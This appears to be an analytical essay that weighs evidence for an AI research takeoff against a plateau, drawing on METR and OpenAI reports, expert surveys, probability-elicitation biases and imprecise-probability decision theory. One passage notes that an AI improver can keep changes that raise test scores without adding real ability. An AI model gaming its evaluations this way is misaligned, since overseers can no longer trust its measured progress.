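Models do worst where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires similar judgement, and developers can't easily train for it because the results take a long time.

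Large increases in activity may therefore bring much smaller increases in progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If all those days were equally valuable, the agents would make the research workforce four times as large, and with λ = 0.8 progress would be three times as fast. OpenAI doesn't expect progress to keep up with its activity figures. Its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that research has many potential bottlenecks and that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

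Checking results is one such bottleneck. If checking used to take a fifth of research time and agents speed up only the rest, research can go at most five times as fast. The limit would be lower if agents' results took longer to check than people's. It would disappear only if AI could do the checking reliably.

These weaknesses are only slight evidence of a coming plateau. They could mark the abilities at which AI will stall, but any path to full automation would probably include a period when AI does some research tasks well and others badly. The overall success rate also doubled in seven months.

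### Do the gains compound?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is much better than the evidence that the acceleration will compound.

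The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* distinguishes an AI agent from its improver, the process that proposes changes to the agent, tests them and decides which to keep. An improver can produce a series of better agents without getting better at improving them. Changes can also interfere with one another or undo earlier gains, and an unreliable test can lead the improver to keep changes that raise scores without adding useful abilities. Several generations of better models therefore don't establish that recursive self-improvement is under way.

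A more direct test would give successive models the same starting system, computing budget and deadline, and compare how much each one improves the system. If later models improved it more, that would be evidence that AI is getting better at AI research, but a rapid takeoff would also require those gains to outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Even a clear positive result would cover only a few generations of models, so Ord's mathematical argument about short records would still apply.

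### What the approach to the human level shows about a ceiling

A plateau could be gradual or sudden. In a gradual plateau, the obstacle slows progress long before AI reaches the human level, as when useful training data gradually run short. In a sudden plateau, the obstacle has almost no effect until AI reaches that level. A student who learns only from one teacher's worked answers might improve quickly until they match the teacher, then stop. Similarly, AI that depends on human data, as in Tsvi's argument, could improve ever faster and still stall near the human level.

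The acceleration of 2026 is strong evidence against a gradual plateau but almost none against a sudden one. How much it counts against a plateau overall depends on how likely each kind seemed beforehand. As an illustration, the 2026 observations might have had a 60% chance of occurring if either a takeoff or a sudden plateau lay ahead, and a 20% chance if a gradual plateau did.

| Earlier probability that a plateau would be gradual | Chance of the observations if a plateau lay ahead | Likelihood ratio, takeoff to plateau |
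|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 28% | 2.1 |

Even if these observations could never occur before a gradual plateau, the likelihood ratio in the middle row could rise only to 2, because half of the plateau hypothesis would be unaffected. METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks over the next twelve months is also limited evidence against a plateau, since AI might not reach the relevant ceiling within that time.

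The measurements shouldn't be treated as independent evidence, because longer time horizons, higher index scores and better results on OpenAI's tasks come from overlapping sets of models and may all reflect the same improvements in training. METR's finding that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic adds some evidence for a takeoff, which needs that link in the feedback loop while a plateau doesn't. The poor results on tasks requiring judgement offset part of the evidence for a takeoff.

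Together, the observations of 2026 favour takeoff over a plateau by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 3. A much higher factor would require good evidence that AI can improve at research judgement without people to learn from. A factor below 1 would require a reason to think the acceleration was more likely before a plateau than before a takeoff, and none of the sceptical explanations provides one. They mostly support a one-time speed-up, and the likelihood ratio between that and a takeoff is close to 1 because both predict about a year of faster progress and differ mainly in what happens next.

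## Expert opinion and the meaning of a fifty-fifty answer

AI researchers and professional forecasters disagree about what would follow human-level AI research, even though they have seen much of the same evidence. Their opinions could help set a prior, but most surveys cover a slightly different question, and an answer such as 50% can mean different things depending on who gives it and how the question is worded.

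### What researchers said in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in academia and five worked elsewhere. The 14 core questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether companies would release systems that can do this research, and what risks would follow. After defining an intelligence explosion, the interviewers asked whether participants expected one and which parts they doubted. The interviewers didn't ask for probabilities, and none of the core questions mentioned a plateau.

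Participants largely agreed about the near future. Seventeen expected AI to become very good at coding and then gradually take over AI research. Their predictions diverged about what would happen after that, which is the period the takeoff and plateau hypotheses cover. Sixteen transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, so at least 14 doubted explosive growth but left recursive self-improvement open. Their position fits a modest speed-up, or progress that keeps slowing indefinitely, at least as well as it fits a plateau.

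Company researchers mostly thought that step-by-step improvements to current methods would lead to automated AI research, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

Participants offered several explanations for the split. A former company researcher said that people inside the labs had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate, and company researchers acknowledged that strong believers often leave academia to join them. People at the companies probably know more about what the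 newest systems can do. But they talk to one another and chose their employer partly because of these beliefs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

The split also concerns the route to automated AI research, so it has less to do with takeoff and plateau than it seems to. An academic who thinks breakthroughs are needed could expect human-level AI research to arrive late but still lead to a takeoff. The most direct remark about a plateau came from a company researcher, who saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

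Only 14% of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues looked for a variety of views rather than a random sample. Their counts show which opinions exist among researchers, but not how common each one is.

### The odds that forecasters give

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, helped produce most of the recent estimates. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed several groups, including superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked each group for the probability that AI in 2030 would best match each of three scenarios.

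In the slow scenario, AI can do half the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and completes years of research in months or days.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts every month, used similar scenarios in 2025. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

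| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| LEAP experts | 28% | 49% | 23% |

We can't use these figures as the probabilities of takeoff and plateau. The slow scenario only limits how far AI gets by 2030, which is not the same as a plateau, and the time horizons METR measured in 2026 suggest AI has already passed part of that scenario. The rapid scenario also requires robots that can help in any home or factory, so AI research could take off by 2030 without meeting the full description. The question also didn't ask people to assume that AI had matched human researchers, so someone who gave rapid progress a low probability may just expect AI to reach that level after 2030.

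*Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, at first reported the LEAP figures as the chances of each kind of progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that respondents were asked which of only three scenarios would match reality best, so a complete halt would count as slow progress. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

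The other problem, which titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, is that experts were predicting how the panel would later vote. An answer of 23% for rapid progress could come from an expert who expects a nearly unanimous vote and sees a 23% chance that the verdict will be "rapid". It could also come from an expert who is certain that the outcome will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The second expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

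A small pilot, METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), comes closer to the question about takeoff. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much AI progress as six years at the 2018 to 2024 pace. That tripling would be a mild version of rapid takeoff. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI outperformed people at open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%.

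The forecasters also considered a case in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. It is the closest to the premise that takeoff and plateau share. In this case, the expert forecasters' credence in a threefold acceleration rose from 20% to above 50%, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The unconditional figures are therefore a poor guide to what experts think would happen after human-level AI research. But there were only eight experts, so one or two different answers could have moved the median noticeably. The pilot also gives no figure for a plateau, because a forecaster who rejects a threefold acceleration may expect steady progress, a smaller speed-up or a takeoff after 2029.

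Older surveys mostly asked when AI would reach some level. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Karger and colleagues report that the researchers' median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. We can't tell from either date what the respondents expect to happen next.

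Forecasters have also tended to underestimate short-term progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although that meant solving only five of 15 problems. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before that survey closed. These results are a reason to expect AI to reach human-level research sooner than the median forecast, but they don't test forecasters' judgement about whether progress would then speed up or stop.

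### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Some people who are asked to estimate a risk say "50" because "fifty-fifty" is a common way to say "I have no idea". Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, studied the resulting spike in survey answers, which they call the "50 blip", in a large sample of adolescents and adults. Children, less educated adults and people who were less comfortable with numbers said "50" more often, as did people asked about events they felt little control over. The spike shrank when people were asked what percentage of a population an event would happen to, rather than how likely it was to happen to one person.

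Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) had earlier examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, where 50% is far too high for most people. In two studies, the spike at 50% disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with explicit options instead of supplying their own number. Many of the 50s therefore came from the form of the question, not from a belief that the risk was one half.

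*‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, an online experiment about antibody tests, found such a spike when participants rated their future risk of catching the virus from 0% to 100%. The most common answer was 50%, given by one in ten people, although the median was 35%. Some of them may have meant 50% literally, but we can't tell how many from the distribution alone.

AI researchers are used to numbers, which should make them less likely to use 50% in this way. But few people feel that they control the course of AI, and a takeoff is a single event, so a survey can't ask what percentage of a population will experience one. Both of these features should make this use of 50% more likely.

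Even a moderate number of such answers can distort an average. Suppose 60 people have studied the question and give takeoff an average probability of 20%, while 40 others have no idea and answer 50%. The average for the whole group is 32%, which is 12 percentage points higher than the average among those who have studied the question.

### How the list of options changes the answer

The second finding comes from *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, in which Fox and Clemen (2005) report five studies where people's probabilities drifted towards equal shares of whatever options the questioner listed. They call this partition dependence, and attribute it to people starting with the same probability for every option and then adjusting too little for what they know.

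The first two studies found the effect both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. The next two found that it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking people for probabilities, showed the same bias. The principle of indifference logically gives different answers for different lists, and these experiments show that people's judgements also depend partly on the list.

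A recent replication broadly supported partition dependence. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich had published in 2003. The sample was 603 people in the United States, according to Peer Community In, which reviewed the work. The effect varied more with context than Ding and Feldman had expected.

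*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a simple model in which a judged probability is a weighted average of what the person believes and an equal share for each option. Suppose the equal share gets 30% of the weight. A forecaster who believes takeoff is three times as likely as a plateau, and who has to divide 100% between the two, should answer 75% and 25%. The model instead gives 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 50, or 67.5%, for takeoff and 32.5% for a plateau. The way the question was set up has reduced the odds from three to one to about two to one.

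With the same weight, the economists' answers of 39%, 47% and 14% would correspond to underlying beliefs of about 41%, 53% and 6%. Partition dependence may therefore have more than doubled the probability they gave to rapid progress. If they knew enough to rely less on equal shares, the correction would be smaller. The bias pulls each answer toward a third, so it can't explain why they gave rapid progress so much less than that.

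Careful questionnaire design reduces the problem, but Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that such biases persisted. They proposed correcting the answers with a statistical model. Asking for a lower and an upper probability doesn't avoid the problem either. Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that these ranges also depended on the number of options.

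The same bias can affect people who read scenario exercises. Someone who has read the OECD's four scenarios and is later asked for the odds of each may start from 25% each. Slower progress than today's would then get 50%, because stalling and slowing are separate scenarios, and faster progress would get only 25%. A list with one scenario for slower progress and two for faster progress, perhaps one brief and one sustained, would reverse those shares.

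Scenario writers have good reason to describe several ways progress could weaken, since each may call for a different policy. But readers may then think weaker progress is more likely because more of the scenarios describe it. Writers could limit this effect by stating that the number of scenarios of each type is unrelated to how likely that type is, or by asking readers for their probabilities before showing them the list.

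### Agreement, division or ignorance

When a question offers only takeoff and plateau, an answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret. It could come from someone who means "I don't know", someone who starts with equal shares for the two options and never adjusts, or someone who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced. Karger and colleagues cite a possible example of the last kind. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive economic growth and put its chance by 2100 at roughly 50%, if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed.

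An average of 50% is even less informative, because half the respondents might have said 90% and the other half 10%. A survey could distinguish these cases by publishing individual answers and asking a few more questions.

| Test | Considered agreement | Division | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of answers | Clustered around 50% | Two clusters far from 50% | A spike at exactly 50% |
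| "Is this an estimate, or do you not know?" | Mostly estimates | Mostly estimates | Mostly "don't know" |
| Takeoff split into two options, plateau left whole | Takeoff's total stays near 50% | Each camp's total changes little | Takeoff's total rises towards 67% |

*Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) used the second test. It asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. The third test requires giving different lists to randomly chosen halves of the sample, because people who see both lists may notice that their two sets of answers conflict and adjust them.

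LEAP's data allow a partial version of the first test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in forecasts into the uncertainty that each expert expressed and the disagreement between experts. Across all of the panel's questions, each accounted for about half. A yes-or-no question with an average answer of 50% would produce that result if half of the experts said 15% and the other half said 85%. If everyone said 50%, all of the variation would come from individual uncertainty. The method can therefore detect disagreement, but it can't show whether experts who all say 50% have studied the question or have no idea.

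The surveys of 2025 and 2026 don't show experts converging on even odds. At least three quarters of the economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a probability of no more than 20%, so a spike at 50% can't have affected that result much. In the interviews and the pilot, respondents disagreed about what would follow the automation of AI research, and much of the disagreement depends on what people assume about the automated researchers. None of this evidence compares takeoff with plateau directly, and the respondents relied largely on trends and arguments that a forecaster can examine first-hand, so it should change the odds between the two hypotheses very little.

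A better survey would ask experts to assume that AI can do the whole job of AI research as well as people can. It would then ask separately for the probabilities of a takeoff within ten years, a lasting plateau, and both. The answers would show how much probability experts assign to neither outcome, which a forced choice between the two hides.

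## Ranges of probability and the decisions they support

A credence of 50% can come from long study or from complete ignorance, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. Some philosophers and statisticians therefore represent uncertain beliefs with a range of probabilities. A range can give more information about the evidence, but it also creates problems, especially when someone has to act on it.

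### The same number for two different coins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. The first landed heads in about fifty of a hundred tosses. The second has never been tossed and may be biased in either direction. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems right for both coins, but far more evidence supports it for the first. Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight, which always increases with new evidence, whether the probability rises or falls.

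Defenders of single numbers reply that the amount of evidence behind a credence shows up in how much further evidence moves it. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads at (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2). For a coin that has landed heads in exactly 50 of 100 tosses, this is 51/102, or 50%, and one more head raises it only to 50.5%. For the untested coin, a single head raises it from 50% to 67%. Philosophers call a credence that barely moves resilient. A commenter on Clifton's defense of ranges, *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, argued that a probability of 0.50496847 for rain sounds silly because so many digits suggest that the credence is far more resilient than it is.

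Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten) that a probability doesn't need to convey how much the person giving it knows. For example, he says "no" is the right answer to both "Do vaccines cause autism?" and "Does drinking monkey blood cause autism?", even though scientists have studied only the first question. He adds that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask. That works in conversation, but readers of a policy paper often can't ask.

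Resilience also fails to explain a common pattern of choices that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely than red, since yellow wins both bets. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, but a range does, because the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and people may prefer bets whose odds they know. Some experiments have found the pattern less common than economists used to think, and it may partly reflect a suspicion that the person offering the bet has rigged the urn.

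### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's beliefs. Each function assigns a precise probability to every statement under consideration. The philosopher James M. Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members each have definite opinions and update them by Bayes' rule. The person has a definite view only where all the members agree.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that makes such sets attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. There is no obvious symmetry that would let you apply the principle of indifference, and 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary. Joyce holds that the right response to such evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities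 at all". The statistician Peter Walley also holds that probabilities should be imprecise when there is little information, and regards this as the main reason for using ranges. Elga quotes both of them but disagrees.

On Joyce's view, the set should include every probability function that the evidence doesn't rule out. This can still leave a precise credence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes Joyce's example of an urn full of biased coins, in which every coin that favours heads has a counterpart that favours tails equally strongly. A coin drawn at random could have any bias, but the right credence in heads is exactly 50%, because every function in the set has to reflect the known symmetry. Precisely even odds between takeoff and plateau would require similar knowledge, and the arguments for the two outcomes are not symmetrical.

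A credal set also contains information that its probability ranges leave out. Suppose one committee member gives takeoff 20% and a plateau 10%, while another gives them 60% and 30%. Both members think takeoff is twice as likely as a plateau, but the ranges alone don't show this, because the range for takeoff (20–60%) overlaps with the range for a plateau (10–30%).

Being undecided between two hypotheses is different from judging them equally likely. A forecaster who gives each of two exclusive hypotheses 50% must favour one of them after even the slightest evidence for it. If the evidence is 1.1 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the other, its probability rises to 52%. A forecaster whose probability for the hypothesis ranges from 33% to 81% remains undecided after the same evidence, because the low end of the range is still below 50%. People who say they have no idea whether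 AI will take off or level off often behave like this second forecaster, so fifty-fifty misdescribes their beliefs.

### How evidence moves a range

The range of 33% to 81% comes from the three ways of spreading probability over the returns ratio r. Each gives a different chance that r is above 1, in which case AI progress accelerates. Someone who sees no reason to prefer any of the three could include them all in a credal set. After observing something three times as likely if progress accelerates as if it doesn't, they would multiply the odds of acceleration by 3 for each distribution in the set.

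| Quantity with the even spread | Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r | 33% | 0.48 | 1.44 | 59% |
| Logarithm of r | 58% | 1.40 | 4.20 | 81% |
| r | 81% | 4.33 | 13 | 93% |

The range moves to about 59–93%, so every member now thinks acceleration is more likely than not. A second, independent observation of the same strength would move it to about 81–97%. The members' highest odds are always nine times the lowest, but that ratio makes little difference in probability when all the probabilities are close to 100%.

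The factor of 3 is illustrative. The observations of 2026 hardly distinguish lasting acceleration from a one-time speed-up, so the real factor is probably smaller. Committee members may also disagree about what an observation means. If some think it is three times as likely under acceleration and others think it is equally likely either way, the new range could run from 33% to 93%, wider than before.

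A range of 0 to 100% never moves. The same observation raises a member at 25% to 50%, one at 0.3% to 1%, and one at 97% to 99%, but the range stays the same because some member ends up at every possible credence. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. It also affects a set that leaves out the endpoints and contains every probability strictly between 0 and 100%.

This is awkward for the argument that ignorance justifies equal weight, which treats fifty-fifty as a starting point until better evidence arrives. If complete ignorance means that the evidence excludes nothing, the forecaster's credal set runs from 0 to 100%, and no later evidence would narrow it. A forecaster who expects to learn from evidence has to rule out some probabilities at the start.

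Walley accepts that a completely uninformative starting point leads to an uninformative result, and recommends starting with a very wide range instead. A range of 1% to 99% responds to evidence, but slowly. Five independent observations, each three times as likely under acceleration, would raise its lower end from 1% to 71%. Another proposal is to remove committee members who gave a very low probability to what actually happened.

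Vallinder argues that Walley's kind of solution gives up much of the appeal of ranges. If the set must include everything compatible with the evidence, someone starting an inquiry has to include almost everything, and inertia then affects nearly all of that person's beliefs. Avoiding this means choosing a narrower starting set that isn't determined by the evidence. Advocates of ranges criticise people who choose a single number for making that kind of choice. The philosopher Seamus Bradley is more optimistic, and argues that some imprecise probabilities allow learning and are less affected by irrelevant differences in description than single probabilities are. For the question about AI, a range still depends on judgement, though a range of 33% to 81% depends on it less than a choice of one number within that range.

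### A coin toss that makes a range wider

Roger White, who defends the principle of indifference, devised a puzzle in which new information makes a precise credence vague. A forecaster has no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. The friend then paints over the heads and tails markings so that nobody can see which side is which, and tosses the coin.

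Before the toss, the forecaster's credence in heads is exactly 50%. Suppose the coin lands with the claim facing up. It has then landed heads if the claim is true and tails if the claim is false, so the forecaster's credence in heads must now match their credence in the claim. If their credence in the claim ranges from 0 to 100%, their credence in heads does too. The same would happen if the denial landed facing up. This widening is called dilation.

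White objects that the forecaster knows before the toss that their credence in heads will range from 0 to 100% whichever way the coin lands. According to the Reflection Principle, people who know what they will rationally believe later should believe it now. But before the toss, a credence of 0 to 100% that a fair coin will land heads is absurd. Topey concludes in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that advocates of ranges must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or admit that the credences in White's case should be precise.

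The best reply considers each committee member separately. A member who is 80% confident in the claim moves to 80% for heads if the claim lands facing up, and to 20% if the denial does. Each result has a 50% chance, so the member's expected credence in heads is still 50%. A member who is 20% confident in the claim moves in the opposite direction. Both reason correctly, and they end up disagreeing about heads because they already disagreed about the claim. Losses of opinion like dilation are also rational under a much broader class of theories than those that use ranges, as Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss*.

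News about AI can widen a forecaster's range in a similar way. A sudden jump in test scores might double the odds of acceleration if AI systems' own research caused it, but halve them if the cause was a training method that has since stopped producing gains. A forecaster who starts at 50% and can't say anything about the cause could end up with a range of 33% to 67%. The range has widened even though the forecaster has more evidence, so the width of a range doesn't measure how much evidence someone has. Conflicting evidence can also produce a wide range, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased.

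### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection concerns action. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers two bets, one immediately after the other, and explains both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. People with a single credence who care only about expected winnings never make this mistake, because bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But a range of 10% to 80% extends past both thresholds, so it doesn't settle whether to take either bet. If a person who is undecided about each bet may accept or refuse it, they may refuse both and miss out on a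 guaranteed $5.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then the evidence would determine exact betting odds, which advocates of ranges wanted to avoid. Refusing bet A could narrow the person's range to 60–80%, so they would then accept bet B, but they would have changed their mind about the weather without learning anything about it. Or the person could plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. Elga replies that when the person chooses, bet B offers the same possible gains and losses whether or not anyone offered bet A beforehand, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

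One rule that avoids the mistake is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. Someone following this rule would reason backwards from bet B. If they had refused bet A, they would refuse bet B too, because its expected value could be as low as −$7.50, and they would end up with nothing. If they had accepted bet A, they would accept bet B, because the two bets together guarantee $5. Since $5 is better than nothing, they accept bet A. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* corrects the original paper's claim that this rule could permit refusing both bets.

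Jacob Chandler shows that at least one imprecise model, though not all, satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and finds that Elga gave no good reason to insist on the stronger version. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. It also defends rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and points out that the stricter alternative has odd consequences in other cases.

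Elga's argument therefore doesn't refute ranges, but it identifies a danger for institutions that make decisions one at a time. A government might reject a programme that helps only if AI progress accelerates, because acceleration is unproven. Later, it might reject another that helps only if progress doesn't accelerate, because that is unproven too. If the two programmes together would have been beneficial in either case, the government has made the same mistake as someone who refuses both bets. It can avoid this by judging the programmes together.

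### Where the endpoints come from

If the evidence doesn't justify a credence of exactly 57%, it's unclear how it could justify a range from exactly 33% to exactly 81%. Those endpoints depend on how r is described and on the assumption that it lies between 0.4 and 3.6. Spreading probability evenly over r² gives a 93% chance of acceleration, and spreading it evenly over 1/r² gives 15%. Few people would think about research in those terms, but a forecaster who included them would have a range of 15% to 93%.

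The philosopher Jon Williamson takes this objection further. He argues that if a single number is too precise, so is a single set of numbers, and we would need a set of sets, and so on. He thinks it is sensible to stop at the start, with one probability. Forecasters who can say how much they trust each committee member can average the members' probabilities, and trusting the three spreads equally gives 57%. But equal trust is another application of the principle of indifference, and the average would change if someone added a fourth spread.

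The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic answer that a range can be worth using because it captures something important that a single number misses, even if it doesn't describe anyone's beliefs perfectly. Similarly, someone calculating the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon, someone predicting tides can't, and neither needs to include Venus. Lyon (2017) suggests modeling credences as vague, which avoids claiming that 33% is in the range and 32% is outside it. In practice, it matters more whether moving an endpoint by a few percentage points would change what anyone should do.

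### When a range settles a decision

Many decisions can't wait for certainty. As Bradley notes, engineers have to design flood defences before they know what floods will come. Preparations for a possible acceleration of AI progress likewise have to begin before anyone knows whether it will happen.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and completely prevents a loss that occurs only if progress accelerates. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the probability of acceleration multiplied by the size of the loss. The precaution is worth taking if that product is greater than 1, so the probability must be above 1 ÷ loss. The table shows the payoffs and their expected values at three probabilities.

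| Option | Progress accelerates | It doesn't | Expected value at 33% | At 50% | At 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing, with a possible loss of 4 | −4 | 0 | −1.32 | −2 | −3.24 |
| Do nothing, with a possible loss of 2 | −2 | 0 | −0.66 | −1 | −1.62 |
| Take a precaution that costs an extra 1 if progress doesn't accelerate | −1 | −2 | −1.67 | −1.50 | −1.19 |

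If the possible loss is 4, the threshold is 25%. The whole range from 33% to 81% is above it, so every committee member favours the precaution. They can disagree about how to describe r and still agree on what to do, so arguing about whether the right number is 40% or 70% would be a waste of time. With the wider range of 15% to 93%, they could disagree about the precaution, because the lower end is below the threshold. They would all favour it only if the possible loss were at least about 7.

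If the possible loss is 2, the threshold is 50%, which lies inside the range. Doing nothing is better at 33% and worse at 81%. Different decision rules now give different answers:

- Maximality rules out an option only if every committee member thinks some other option is better. Here it permits both options.
- The worst-case rule compares the lowest expected value of each option. The precaution's is −1 and doing nothing has −1.62, so it recommends the precaution.

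Someone with a single credence of 50% would be exactly indifferent, so a small discount on the precaution would make them take it. Maximality would permit either option with or without the discount.

Maximality often gives no guidance exactly where people want it, so they must rely on other considerations, such as who would bear the burden. The worst-case rule always gives guidance, but it relies heavily on the most pessimistic committee member for each option, whose inclusion may be hard to justify.

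New evidence can resolve the disagreement between the two rules. If the range moves to 59–93%, as in the earlier example, it lies entirely above 50%, and both rules recommend the precaution even when the possible loss is only 2. Before paying for more research, a government could therefore check whether the threshold for its decision lies inside the current range. If it doesn't, a better estimate of r is unlikely to change the decision.

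### The cost of preparing for a takeoff that never comes

The precaution considered so far is equally burdensome whether or not progress accelerates. Others are more burdensome if it doesn't. For example, a government might require a long safety review before developers can use AI systems for research. A takeoff would soon show whether the reviews were needed. Without one, nobody could be sure that the danger had passed, and the rule might stay in force for many years, delaying useful work in medicine and other fields.

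The last row of the table represents this by subtracting a further 1 from the precaution's value if progress doesn't accelerate. When the possible loss is 4, the threshold rises from 25% to 40%, so the members no longer agree. When the possible loss is 2, it rises from 50% to 67%, and the worst-case rule now favors doing nothing, because the precaution's lowest expected value is −1.67, slightly worse than −1.62 for doing nothing. If the upper end of the range were 85% instead of 81%, the lowest expected value of doing nothing would be −1.70, and the rule would favor the precaution again. The result therefore depends on the choice of endpoints, which anyone who relies on the worst-case rule should acknowledge.

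The government can partly control the cost. It could limit the extra cost with a review requirement that expires after two years unless legislators renew it, or with a plan that takes effect only if measured progress passes an agreed speed. A rapid takeoff might leave too little time to carry out such a plan, however. A precaution may also fail. If the original one averted only half of a loss of 4, it would be worth taking only above a probability of 50%, the same threshold as for a loss of 2.

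### Why equal credence does not mean equal preparation

Suppose someone gives takeoff and a plateau a 30% probability each and can spend 1 unit preparing for either. If takeoff happens, preparation would avert a loss of 10 units, because governments would otherwise have to improvise controls within months. If a plateau happens, preparation would avert a loss of 2 units, perhaps because companies would have borrowed less to build data centres. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units for takeoff and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units for a plateau. Only preparing for takeoff has an expected benefit greater than the 1 unit spent, even though the probabilities are equal.

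Unequal probabilities can also justify equal preparation. A 10% chance of losing 20 and a 40% chance of losing 5 both give an expected loss of 2, so a person who spends the same amount preparing for each does not necessarily consider them equally likely.

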